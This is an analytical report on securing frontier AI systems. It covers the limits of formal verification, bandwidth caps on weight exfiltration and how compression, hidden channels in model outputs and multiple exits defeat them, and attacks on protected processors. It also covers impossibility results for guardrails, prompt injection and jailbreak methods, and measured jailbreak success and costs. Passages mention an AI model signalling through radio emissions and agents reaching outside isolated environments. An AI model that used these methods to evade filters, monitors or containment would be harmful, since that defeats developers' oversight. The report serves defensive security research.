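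A proof can rest on a false assumption for years before the public learns of it. The Wi-Fi proof was 12 years old when KRACK appeared, and mainstream processors had used speculative execution for more than 20 years before Spectre. During that time, the assumptions held as far as the public knew. An intelligence service that studies such assumptions full-time could have found the gaps earlier and would have had good reason to keep them secret. A valid proof is therefore good evidence of security against attacks on the part it covers, but much weaker evidence of security against an attacker who may know which of its assumptions is false.

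### How much of an AI system has anyone verified?

A large AI model runs on servers full of specialised chips, usually graphics processors (GPUs). The software above them includes drivers, an operating system, programs that do the arithmetic, and services that handle customers' requests. Very little of this hardware and software has been mathematically proved correct. Even seL4 loses some of its guarantees on the processors common in data centres, as its *Verified Configurations* and *Development Roadmap* show.

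| Processor (example board) | Code matches specification | Integrity | Confidentiality | Machine code matches C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm (Sabre Lite) | proved | proved | proved | proved |
| 64-bit RISC-V (HiFive) | proved | proved | proved | not listed |
| 64-bit Arm (Jetson TX2) | proved | proved, according to the roadmap | planned for the second quarter of 2026 | not listed |
| 64-bit x86 | proved | not listed | not listed | not listed |

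The project lists a complete set of proofs only for a small 32-bit board. Many AI servers use 64-bit x86 processors, for which it lists neither of the two security theorems. Servers also need the versions that use several processor cores at once, and those are unverified.

GPUs raise a further difficulty because they read and write the server's memory directly, and the seL4 project has to assume that such devices are absent or access only the memory they should. Servers have a hardware unit that can restrict which memory a device reaches, but none of the verified configurations covers it. A quadcopter's designers can meet the assumption by leaving such devices out, but in an AI server it applies to the chips that hold the weights.

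Amazon has applied formal verification to its Nitro Isolation Engine, a small program that keeps customers' virtual machines apart by controlling which memory each can reach. Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, reports about 260,000 lines of models and proofs, which cover correctness, confidentiality and integrity "for all operations". In June 2026, Saidi wrote in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the proofs cover the operations that start, run and shut down a virtual machine, and that Amazon plans to extend them. This narrower description is safer to rely on. The proofs assume that the compiler and hardware are correct, and the engine runs on servers with Amazon's own Graviton5 processors, which are general-purpose chips. When Saidi wrote, Amazon planned to let outsiders inspect the source code and proofs but had not yet done so. Even so, the engine shows that a company can verify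 an important component and sell it at scale.

Other researchers have begun to verify the arithmetic. GPU kernels are programs that run on a GPU, and are unrelated to operating-system kernels like seL4. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) presents Volta, a tool that proves an optimised GPU kernel computes the same thing as a reference version. It works for matrix multiplication and several forms of attention, the operation a language model uses to relate words to one another.

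*Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) covers GPU kernels written by language models, some of which pass the usual tests but fail on other inputs. The paper also identifies errors that escape verification methods which treat computer numbers as ordinary real numbers or integers. For example, 32-bit floating-point numbers keep only about seven digits. In exact arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 equals 1, but a computer using these numbers and working from left to right loses the 1 in the first addition and returns 0. A valid proof about real numbers would miss this error, just as a proof about an idealised processor misses Spectre.

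Proving a GPU kernel correct can help against sabotage, since an attacker who altered the kernel to give wrong answers would invalidate its proof. It does little against theft, because a kernel can multiply two matrices correctly while somebody copies them from memory.

RAND's 2024 list of measures for SL5 includes "formal hardware verification of key components". This makes sense because the software proofs all assume correct hardware, and chipmakers have long experience with the method. Intel's engineers reported in 2009 that they had used formal verification instead of conventional testing as the main check on the execution unit of a Core i7 processor. But later Core i7 processors were vulnerable to Spectre, which exploits timing. The engineers had checked that instructions gave the right results, which they did, but a theorem about timing would have needed a different specification. Hardware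 verification also covers only the design, so it can't reveal that a factory or a supplier has built something else, which an OC5 attacker might try to arrange.

The labor required has so far kept proofs small. seL4's original proof took 11 person-years for 10,000 lines of code. At that rate, an operating system with 10 million lines would need 11,000 person-years. Designers can shrink the part that needs a proof, as RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes for purpose-built facilities with minimal features. Language models may also reduce the labor, and *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* applies them to theorems about seL4. This is one of the safer uses of an untrusted AI system, because a proof checker rejects an invalid proof whoever wrote it.

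The more than 20 leaders and experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) considered formal verification important but not the most urgent priority, and ranked it ninth by importance. They gave fourth place to special hardware that shields weights and other sensitive components while they are in use.

Even if proofs took less work, people would still have to write the specification, which is hard for model weights. A theorem that no information about the weights leaves the building would be false of any useful system, because every answer to a customer depends on the weights and so reveals a little about them. The theorem has to permit some outflow. Nitro's confidentiality theorem, as Mulligan describes it, already makes an exception for information that a virtual machine may release. A proof can establish that information about the weights leaves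 only through the permitted channel, but somebody still has to decide how much the channel may carry before a patient attacker could reconstruct the model.

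## Physical isolation and limits on data leaving a facility

The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, and a thief who wants to copy them over a network has to send all of that data through the building's outgoing connection. Even a highly skilled attacker can't make that connection carry more data than its hardware allows. RAND (2024) therefore expects the theft of weights to be easier to monitor or prevent than the theft of a model's architecture, which an engineer can memorize.

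A developer could use hardware to limit the speed of the outgoing connection and claim that the weights can't leave quickly even if an attacker controls every computer inside. Zero-days don't affect this claim. It depends on the size of the weights and the speed of the link, which the developer can measure, and on the assumption that nothing leaves by another route.

### How slow the link has to be

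If the weights take up *M* bits and the link carries at most *B* bits per second, copying them takes

*T* = *M* / *B*

Two terabytes are 1.6 × 10^13 bits. At 1 megabit (a million bits) per second, they need 1.6 × 10^7 seconds, or about 185 days. That might outlast a criminal gang's patience, but OC5 operations last for years. To hold out for two years, or about 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, the developer has to lower the cap to

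*B* = 1.6 × 10^13 / 6.3 × 10^7 ≈ 250,000 bits per second

This is 250 kilobits per second, about half the speed of an early home broadband connection. The developer can also shorten the time available to the thief by replacing its model every year and destroying the old weights. An unfinished copy is then only part of an outdated model, and a cap of 500 kilobits per second is enough.

A 250-kilobit-per-second link can carry about 450 million English words a day. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) assume in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that the average user of a text service generates about 5,000 words a day, so the link could serve about 90,000 people. A service with 100 million daily users would need about 280 megabits per second, and at that speed two terabytes can leave in 16 hours. A cap strict enough to delay a state for years is therefore practical for a company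 that uses its model mainly for its own research, but not for one that runs a popular chatbot.

Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) proposes easing this conflict by compressing the answers. The strong model runs inside the protected building, and copies of a weaker model run inside and outside it. Both copies predict the next word of each answer, and the link carries only the information the outside copy needs to correct its predictions. The developer has to accept that the weaker model could be stolen, because one copy runs outside the building.

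In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) reduced text to about 3% of its original size by having a model shorten each answer before compressing it. At that ratio, the service with 100 million users would still need about 8 megabits per second, more than 30 times the cap.

In a more extreme method, a small model asks a large one ten yes-or-no questions about the small model's attempt at a problem, so only the ten answers, one bit each, have to cross the link. On easier benchmarks, the small model then solved 23% to 72% of the problems that it had got wrong and the large model had got right. But it often did nearly as well when it answered the questions itself. On grade-school maths, it solved 23% of these problems with the large model's help and 19% without it, and on a set of harder competition problems it did slightly better alone. Much of the gain seems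 to come from the extra attempts rather than the ten bits, so the method is not yet a way to deliver a strong model's work through a tiny link.

Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood's proposal, thought there was about a 25% chance that upload limits can cheaply stop anyone from extracting the weights without bypassing physical security. He gave about 60% to the weaker claim that they are a useful line of defence. These are rough guesses, and he says he is not a security expert. He thinks the main uncertainty is how much text a leading model will have to produce. Roy Rinberg, the lead author of the compression experiments, writes that Anthropic has adopted upload limits to prevent the theft of weights.

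### Ways around the cap

The calculation uses the size of the file on disk, but a thief can shrink the file before sending it. Developers compress their models too, usually by a factor of two to four, but they need the compressed model to run efficiently. A thief can accept a badly damaged copy and repair it later with further training. Brown and colleagues tested this by replacing groups of weights with the nearest entries from a small table, then retraining the model.

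| Compression of a two-terabyte file | Time at 1 megabit per second | Cap needed for two years |
|---|---|---|
| none | 185 days | 250 kilobits per second |
| 16 times | 12 days | 16 kilobits per second |
| 32 times | 6 days | 8 kilobits per second |
| 100 times | 44 hours | 2.5 kilobits per second |

The evidence is best for the smallest of these reductions. Brown and colleagues compressed a 1.5-billion-parameter model by a factor of about 14, from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, and its score on a test of general knowledge fell from 56.5% to 54.9%. A 7-billion-parameter model fell from 70.5% to 61.2% when compressed by a factor of only seven, although it received much less retraining. The case for a factor of 100 or more rests largely on a 70-billion-parameter model whose compressed weights stayed close to the originals, but the researchers did not fully test whether that model still worked.

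A developer facing OC5 attackers would still be wise to plan for the larger reductions, because they may have better methods than the published ones. The reduction factors are smaller if the two-terabyte file already uses fewer than 16 bits per parameter.

Small leaks matter more when the cap on outgoing data is lower. A cap counts the bits in each message, but its timing also carries information. If a compromised server sends 20 messages a second and chooses one of 1,024 slightly different delays for each, it transmits another 200 bits per second. That adds only 0.08% to a cap of 250 kilobits per second, but 8% to a cap of 2.5 kilobits per second. Sending messages of fixed size at fixed times would close this leak.

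A second exit helps the thief much more. Every site has the same weights, so a thief inside ten sites can take a tenth from each. If the cap would stretch the theft to two years at one site, the thief now needs only 73 days. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case in which 10,000 compromised servers each leak one ten-thousandth of the model before anybody can react. The cap therefore has to cover all the exits together, including any the developer uses for backups, monitoring and maintenance.

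The times in the table assume that the thief can fill the whole link. A thief who wants to stay hidden has to share it with real traffic, for example by controlling many customer accounts and hiding data in the wording of the answers they receive. Brown and colleagues estimate the time in days as

*T* = *M* × *c* / (*E* × *N* × *s*)

Here *c* is the fraction of the model's size left after compression, *E* is the number of bits each account receives per day, *N* is the number of accounts, and *s* is the share of those bits that can hide stolen data. For a model with 1.8 trillion parameters, 200,000 accounts and 10% of bits able to hide stolen data, extracting the weights through a text-only service would take 6,000 days. Compressing the weights 32 times cuts this to 188 days. If the service also produces images and half an hour of speech per user each day, extracting the uncompressed weights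 would take six days.

The calculation also assumes that the defender has a 0.1% chance of noticing the theft on any given day. Without compression, the text-only theft takes about 6,000 days, so the thief's chance of finishing it unnoticed is 0.999^6000, or about 0.2%. Compression raises that chance to about 83%. The daily figure is a guess, and a state's best operators may be much harder to notice.

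Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues try to reduce the share of a model's output that could hide stolen data. A separate, trusted server repeats the model's calculations with the same random numbers and checks whether the model would have produced that output. In their example, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The check works only if the attacker has not also compromised the trusted server, so it depends on an assumption about the attacker's skill that a plain hardware cap avoids.

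Most of these estimates may be too optimistic in treating an incomplete copy as nearly worthless. The compression method stores a rough version of each group of weights first and then adds corrections. A thief could therefore send the rough version of the whole model first, start using it, and improve it for as long as the connection lasts.

A thief can also copy a model's abilities without taking any weights, by collecting its answers and training another model to imitate them. Brown and colleagues report that such imitations usually perform much worse than the original. But a cap of just under two terabytes over two years still allows about 330 billion words of answers. That is a large training set, and the cap can't block imitators without also blocking customers.

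The simplest way around the cap is to carry the weights out of the building. A memory card the size of a fingernail can hold two terabytes. Carrying a full card out the door in one minute moves data about a million times as fast as the 250-kilobit link. Greenblatt wants a building with a single entrance, thick concrete walls, searches of everyone who leaves, and groups of five workers who watch each other. He concedes that a non-metallic storage device might still get past a metal detector. With these precautions, the claim depends on guards and searches as well as on the cap.

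### The SL5 draft's design

Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard combines a bandwidth cap with an air gap around the "SL5 Network", where a developer trains and uses its most sensitive models. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* reports that some experts believe today's commercial products and best practices cannot defend internet-connected systems against states.

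The network contains "weight enclaves", which hold the weights and the machines that need direct access to them. Each enclave occupies a single facility. Its machines run only software that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed, and nobody may write code interactively there. Research experiments designed by a model run outside the enclave. Hardware limits how fast data can leave, and the draft relies on this limit if attackers evade detection and get past the other defences.

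The draft gives no number for the cap and lists the threshold as an open question. According to the draft, the method works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave. To keep those outputs small, a developer could remove the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, or send out only a plan for an experiment and have a weaker model carry it out. This is more practical for the draft's main use case, a company automating its own research, than for a public service.

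Transfers too large for the cap have to travel on encrypted disks. Sites that train a model together normally exchange large amounts of data continuously, so this rule may make such training infeasible. The rule also creates a route for theft that the bandwidth calculation doesn't cover. A thief who copies an encrypted disk in transit then needs only the key, and a 256-bit key crosses a 250-kilobit link in about a thousandth of a second. The draft calls for developers to keep keys in protected hardware and to require two people's approval for sensitive operations. The disk's security depends on those measures, because the size of the weights no longer slows a thief down.

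The SL5 Network can include buildings in different cities, and an outsider could tap the lines between them. The draft requires two encryption devices in series at each end of such a line, from different suppliers, so that a flaw or backdoor in one does not expose the data. It leaves open whether this is enough to protect a long-distance link from a state. It also does not apply the two-supplier rule to the device that enforces the cap, where a backdoor would be at least as useful to a thief. Redwood's proposal does include several independent monitors on the outgoing cable, some made by unusual processes to avoid a common backdoor.

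Data can also leave a facility without passing through a cable. Nevo lists leaked emanations and digital access to air-gapped networks among the methods an attacker might use. The draft requires buildings that block radio signals, power supplies that hide changes in consumption, and shielded racks for the machines that process the weights. The racks must weaken signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power, although that figure may be relaxed. The draft also considers whether an advanced AI model could deliberately vary a machine's radio emissions to send messages.

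None of this shielding stops a trusted employee from carrying data out. Under the draft, only staff with the highest level of vetting may enter the protected areas without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times. But a private employer can vet staff using only the records that the law lets it see. The draft leaves open whether private vetting can be sufficient at SL5 or whether governments have to take part. If it isn't sufficient, a state might recruit both members of a pair, and taking data out on a memory card would be practical again.

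An air gap also has to hold in practice. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged an Iranian nuclear site, crossed an air gap on removable media, and in 2026 AI agents reached outside systems from environments that their developers believed were isolated. The cap on outgoing data does not protect against sabotage like Stuxnet's, because it does not limit what enters, and a harmful program or poisoned document can be small enough to enter in seconds.

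### Protected processors and the attacks of 2025

Guards and cables do not stop administrators and software inside the building from accessing the machines. Confidential computing is meant to protect data from both. A processor sets aside part of its memory as a trusted execution environment, encrypts it, and denies access even to the operating system. The processor can also sign a statement of which software it is running, a procedure called remote attestation. The model's owner sends the key that decrypts the weights only after checking this statement. In a paper on using this technology for AI models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish between protecting customers' data and protecting the model itself.

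In 2025 academic researchers published three physical attacks on such processors, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Each uses a small device placed between the processor and its memory chips. To save time, the affected processors encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way every time, so someone with access to the connection can recognise or replay the encrypted data. WireTap and TEE.fail also recovered keys that sign attestations. An attacker with such a key could make an unprotected machine look protected, and the model's owner would then send that machine the decryption key.

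Intel and AMD, which make the processors, responded that physical attacks were outside their threat models. The attacks therefore did not contradict the companies' claims, but they showed how cheaply someone can carry out an attack that the threat models exclude. The equipment cost about $1,000 or less, which is within RAND's budget for an amateur, though the work also took specialist knowledge and access to the machine. An OC5 operation that has recruited a technician would have both, so a developer that relies on confidential computing against a state still needs the guards and searches.

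AI chips can have the same problem because they rely on the computer around them. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the main processor's trusted execution environment to isolate memory and verify code. They want AI chips that enforce their own isolation and resist tampering where the weights are unencrypted during calculation. They also note that encryption does not stop an attacker from combining several authorised operations into a sequence that leaks data. A chip could prevent this by accepting only approved sequences, but it is unclear whether that would work for everything a developer needs to run. Chipmakers need years to add such features, so a developer that wants them by 2028 has to request them now.

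### RAND's secure inference data centre

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not currently possible. In *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published in August 2026, RAND describes facilities designed for SL5 and says organisations can build them today with proven technologies. The two reports deal with different systems, so the later claim does not reverse the earlier one.

The 2024 report assumes that customers need constant online access to a model, which it notes limits how far a developer can isolate the weights. The facilities in the 2026 report only run finished models to answer requests (inference), with limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND acknowledges that these constraints limit general use, and recommends the facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A commercial developer that updates its software every day and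 serves millions of people could not move its business into such a facility.

The design uses data diodes, which are one-way data links. An optical diode has only a light source at one end and only a detector at the other, so no software command can send data backwards. A facility that only receives data needs a single diode pointing inward, and no data can leave through it. An inference facility also has to return answers, so it needs a second diode pointing outward. Together, the two diodes amount to a two-way connection, but the defender can inspect and limit each direction separately, and can make the incoming line fast without giving a thief a fast way to send data out.

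Ordinary internet software does not work well over a diode, because it waits for the receiver to confirm receipt. The facility therefore needs special protocols, and RAND proposes formally verifying those that carry data between its separate zones. This combines the two kinds of evidence well, because the hardware restricts where data can flow and the proof covers a small program that handles the permitted flow. Neither rules out an incorrectly installed diode or a hidden return path added by a supplier, so someone still has to inspect the equipment.

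RAND's phrase "proven technologies" refers to the components, such as diodes, partitioned systems and formal methods, which organisations have used for years. RAND also recommends that organisations begin detailed design and prototyping, so the complete facility was still a proposal in August 2026. The claim that it could resist a state is theoretical, although narrower and more plausible than the same claim about a commercial cloud service.

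The narrower scope also leaves out what happens to the weights before they reach the facility. An inference facility receives a model trained elsewhere, usually on a much larger and busier system whose staff change the software all the time. A state that copies the weights from the training system does not need to attack the inference facility. A developer that cites the 2026 report to support an SL5 claim would have to show that the training site, the backups and the transfer between sites were protected to the same standard.

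## Proofs and expert attacks on the model's own behaviour

A data centre with a data diode in each direction still has to accept requests and return answers, and an attacker needs nothing more to attempt a jailbreak. The developer therefore needs separate evidence that the model will refuse harmful requests, or that safeguards around the model will stop it from complying, whatever the attacker types.

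### Why a language model is harder to verify than a kernel

seL4's rule about memory is simple to state: each component may write to certain addresses and no others. Nobody has written a comparable specification of "harmful output". A paragraph on how a virus attaches to human cells helps a vaccine researcher, and it also helps somebody who wants to make the virus more infectious. Apostol Vassilev is a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, gives the example of a user who asks how people break the encryption that banks use. The user may want history, academic cryptography or attack instructions, and the wording does not settle which.

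Specialists with time to think also disagree about what is harmful. The research non-profit FAR.AI assembled a set of harmful test requests and had two experts rate each of the more technical ones. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the experts partly disagreed about the chemistry and explosives requests, perhaps because many of the procedures also have industrial or educational uses. A developer can specify something narrower, such as "the output contains none of these 500 phrases", and prove that a filter enforces it, but attackers would get around the filter by using other words.

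A language model also mixes instructions with data, which ordinary software can keep apart. A processor can mark a region of memory as data and refuse to execute it. A well-written database program sends a customer's name separately from the command that looks it up, so if a customer enters a command as a name, the program treats it as text. A language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and any web pages or emails it reads as a single sequence of tokens. Developers train models to give the developer's rules priority, but no mechanism enforces this learned tendency. If a user asks for a summary of an email that contains an order to forward the user's messages to a stranger, the model may follow the order. This is called prompt injection, and it differs from a jailbreak in that the attacker is a third party and the user is the victim. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker.

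### Vassilev's theorem

In NIST's announcement of his May 2026 article in *IEEE Security & Privacy*, Vassilev concludes that no finite set of guardrails can resist every adversarial prompt.

He starts from three premises. There are infinitely many prompts, because a prompt can be a string of any length. Infinitely many of them are forbidden, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by putting a harmless sentence in front of it. Guardrails are computations, which he represents as a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if the statement is true and comes with a proof the program can verify. The argument then adapts Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

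1. Pick a number *n* and consider the statement "every program that outputs the prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits".
2. There are fewer than 2^(*n*+1) programs of *n* bits or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since infinitely many prompts are forbidden, the statement is true of infinitely many of them.
3. Write a program that goes through the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs in order of length. It outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof of the statement.
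4. This program is short. It consists of fixed instructions and the number *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits. If the instructions take 10,000 bits and *n* is a million, the total is about 10,020 bits.
5. If the program ever output a prompt, then a program of 10,020 bits would output that prompt, and the statement that every such program is longer than a million bits would be false. The checker accepts only true statements, so the program never outputs anything. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts, but the checker accepts no proof of it for any of them.

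This much is sound if a program can list the forbidden prompts. Vassilev then infers that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but the proof as written does not support that step. The unprovable statement concerns the length of the programs that can produce a prompt, and a filter can block the prompt without this information. For example, a policy that forbids every prompt containing the word "bomb" satisfies the theorem's premises, yet a one-line program can enforce it without error. People can still ask about bombs without using the word, but that is because the policy describes harm badly, not because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

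Vassilev offers a second theorem for real models, which accept prompts only up to a certain length. But if the number of prompts is finite, a perfect filter exists in theory, as a table with the right verdict for each prompt. Nobody could build this table, because with 100,000 possible tokens and room for a million of them, the number of full-length prompts is a 1 followed by five million zeros. The obstacle for real systems is therefore the computing resources a perfect filter would need.

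Even if Vassilev is right that every set of guardrails has a bypass, it doesn't follow that an attacker can find one. An encrypted file of stolen weights has a key that decrypts it, but nobody expects an attacker to find it among 2^128 candidates. Vassilev himself points out that his proof doesn't show attackers how to find a bypass. How hard that is remains an empirical question, and so far guardrails have withstood attacks much less well than ciphers have.

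His practical advice relies on the difference between a bypass that exists and one that somebody has found. He wants developers to search for new bypasses constantly, update their guardrails and limit the damage when an attack succeeds, until a new exploit costs more than attackers can spend. He compares such exploits to zero-days in conventional software, which have often taken a state's resources to find and use. This goal is sensible against criminals, but it doesn't cover an OC5 attacker, which could probably afford the search.

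### What filters cannot do

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove a firmer impossibility result about the filter's verdicts themselves in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*. They call a guard exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. If a model can produce any string of text, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always determine whether an output breaks it. Many policies about what an output would do are undecidable, unlike a list of banned phrases.

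For example, suppose a model must never output a program that deletes the user's files. For any program P, we can write a program Q that simulates P and then deletes the files. Q breaks the rule if and only if P finishes. An exact guard could therefore be used to determine whether any program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

Under an undecidable policy, every guard misjudges infinitely many outputs. Amer and colleagues stress that little can be inferred from this about how often a guard will err in practice, because infinitely many strings can still be a negligible share of what a model writes. A guard could also avoid ever passing a forbidden output, but it would then have to block infinitely many harmless ones, which some developers could accept. For example, a model restricted to ten fixed messages can't explain how to make a weapon, though it is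 very limited.

Amer and colleagues also show that controlling actions can succeed where judging text fails. A monitor that watches Q run can block the delete command when Q issues it, without having to predict whether Q will. This enforcement is exact if an algorithm can recognise the forbidden sequences of actions, and if the monitor sees every action and can stop it. The method does not help when the text itself does the harm, as with instructions for a weapon, because the harm is done once somebody has read them.

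Exactness is a demanding standard, and a developer might settle for a fast filter that is right nearly always. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models even this is out of reach. They use time-lock puzzles, which anyone can create quickly but nobody can solve without a long calculation. Their puzzle asks for

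*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

where *r* is a random number and *n* is the product of two secret primes. Without the primes, the best known method is to square *r* again and again, *t* times. Extra computers don't speed this up, because each squaring needs the result of the one before. Somebody who knows the primes can shorten the exponent and finish in a few thousand steps, even if *t* is a billion.

In the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the solution to a puzzle as the key, and hides the result in the seemingly random word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. A filter with too little time to solve the puzzle can't distinguish this prompt from an innocent one. The model has more time, so it solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and complies.

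This works only if the filter is much faster than the model, which is realistic because a filter as large as the model would greatly increase the computation needed for every answer. The model must also look for hidden puzzles and obey what it finds in them, which is less realistic. Ball and colleagues build such a model for the proof and concede that its behaviour is contrived. A companion theorem covers filters on outputs, even filters that run longer than the model, but its definition of harm is also constructed for the proof. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety cannot come from filters outside the model. This goes further than the theorems, which show that some models defeat such filters but leave open whether any ordinary model does. They defend contrived results by citing a supposedly theoretical flaw in the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, which thieves used to take more than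 $60 million in 2016.

### Guarantees that do hold

Researchers have proved some protective results about machine learning. The best known is randomized smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter developed for image classifiers in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). An attacker can often make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing its pixels so slightly that people don't notice. The defender therefore adds random noise to the picture many times, classifies each noisy copy and takes the most common label. Suppose that the winning label appears with a probability of at least *p*ₐ, that every other label has at most *p*ᵦ, and that the noise has standard deviation *σ*. Then no attacker can change the result by altering the picture by less than the certified radius

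*R* = (*σ* / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*ₐ) − Φ⁻¹(*p*ᵦ))

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. With *σ* = 0.5, *p*ₐ = 0.9 and *p*ᵦ = 0.1, the radius is 0.64. A typical test image has about 150,000 pixel values, each between 0 and 1. An attacker who spread a change of that size evenly across them could alter each value by about 0.0017, less than half a step on the usual 255-step brightness scale.

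The guarantee is small but holds against any attacker, including one who has stolen the classifier. The main caveat is that the defender can only estimate the probabilities from a sample of noisy copies, so in the original experiments each certificate had a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

Prompts have no equivalent of this radius, because the number of words changed doesn't show how much the meaning has changed. For example, adding "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning, and a thorough paraphrase changes every word without changing the meaning. A jailbreak also doesn't have to be close to any prompt the defender has seen.

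Aounon Kumar and colleagues obtained a guarantee for a narrower case in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023). Some attacks append nonsense text to a harmful request to get it past a filter. Their method removes tokens from the end one at a time and checks each shortened version. If the attacker added no more tokens than the method removes, one of these versions is the original request, so a filter that recognises the original will catch the attack. The number of checks rises steeply if the attacker may insert tokens anywhere, because there are about 79 million ways to remove up to five tokens from a 100-token prompt. The guarantee also doesn't apply if the original request is phrased so that the filter fails to recognise it.

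CaMeL's guarantee comes from the design of the system around the model. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) for assistants that can send emails or move files. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and his address is in some meeting notes. One model receives only this request and writes a short program to open the notes, find the address and send the document. Another model reads the notes and extracts the address, but can't take any actions. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a security policy before every action.

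An order hidden in the notes can't add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never saw the notes. The order could still replace Bob's address with the attacker's, so the policy has to catch that, for example by allowing the document to go only to people who already have access to it. Neither protection depends on a model recognising an attack, so a cleverer prompt doesn't weaken them. Conventional code enforces both, and engineers could in principle verify that code as the seL4 team verified its kernel. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test for such assistants, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

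The guarantee doesn't cover false content. A malicious email can still make the assistant summarize it misleadingly, since this requires no forbidden action. People also have to write the policies, and users who must approve many actions may stop reading what they approve. An outsider might still infer private data through side channels, such as how many times the program fetches a web page. Above all, CaMeL treats the user's instructions as trusted, so it doesn't protect against jailbreaks.

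### Expert attacks on published defences

No one has proved a limit on what a determined user can get a general-purpose chatbot to say. The evidence has to come from people who try, and their results depend heavily on how hard they try. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original evaluations had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

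The original evaluations had mostly used fixed lists of known attacks or general-purpose search methods, while Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence. Two of the defences try to keep a model focused on the user's task, one by separating trusted from untrusted text with special markers and the other by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. A fixed list of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against them, but an automated search that kept revising its prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time. In a contest, over 500 participants found 265 successful attacks on the first defence and 178 on the second.

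The defences were the same in both evaluations, so the rise from 1% to 95% came entirely from the attackers. The researchers, many from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used existing types of attack and a large amount of computing power. They tested each defence by itself and didn't try to measure how few resources an attack needed to succeed.

Companies usually combine several defences, such as a filter on inputs, a model trained to refuse and a filter on outputs. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026), in *STACK*, built such a pipeline from openly available models. They set the filters so strictly that the pipeline refused 15% of harmless requests, which would be impractical for most products. On a set of especially dangerous requests, the best earlier attack always failed. They also attacked the pipeline in stages, finding a way past each component in turn and then combining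 these methods, and succeeded on 71% of the requests.

If, for example, each of three layers independently stops all but one in 1,000 attempts, an attacker who has to get past all three at once needs about a billion attempts. An attacker who can see which layer stopped an attempt can defeat them one at a time, in about 3,000 attempts. McKenzie and colleagues assumed that the attacker could see this, and wrote that the interface to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 revealed it. A developer can hide this information, but that may not be enough. The researchers also developed an attack on a substitute pipeline, then used it on the original without practising there, and it succeeded on 33% of the requests. The original was a small model with filters they had assembled themselves, so this result may not carry over to commercial products.

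The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has worked with most of the leading developers of commercial AI. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the institute, Davies says the team has jailbroken every model it has tried to test. Jailbreaking one model took about ten minutes with an attack that was already public, while another model, released six months later, took more than seven hours. Davies attributes such gains mainly to deliberate investment by developers, for example in separate filters, and only slightly to models becoming more capable. The gains are also uneven within a single model. On one, requests about biological misuse took about five hours to unlock, while other harmful requests took about ten minutes.

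Seven hours of expert work will deter a casual user, but an OC5 operation with a thousand people has about 1.8 million working hours a year.

### The cost of finding a universal jailbreak

Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. They collected 67 techniques, mostly from publications and online forums, which combine into more than 100 million possible attacks. They drew 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by hand. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it produced specific, usable answers to at least 54 of the 72 harmful requests (75%) in one domain. The domains were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

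Testing every attack on every request would have cost too much. The team first ran each attack on eight requests per domain, continued with 24 others if at least half of those worked, and used the full set only for the attacks that passed again. These are the results for the four newest models, as of mid-July 2026:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
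|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200, if one exists |

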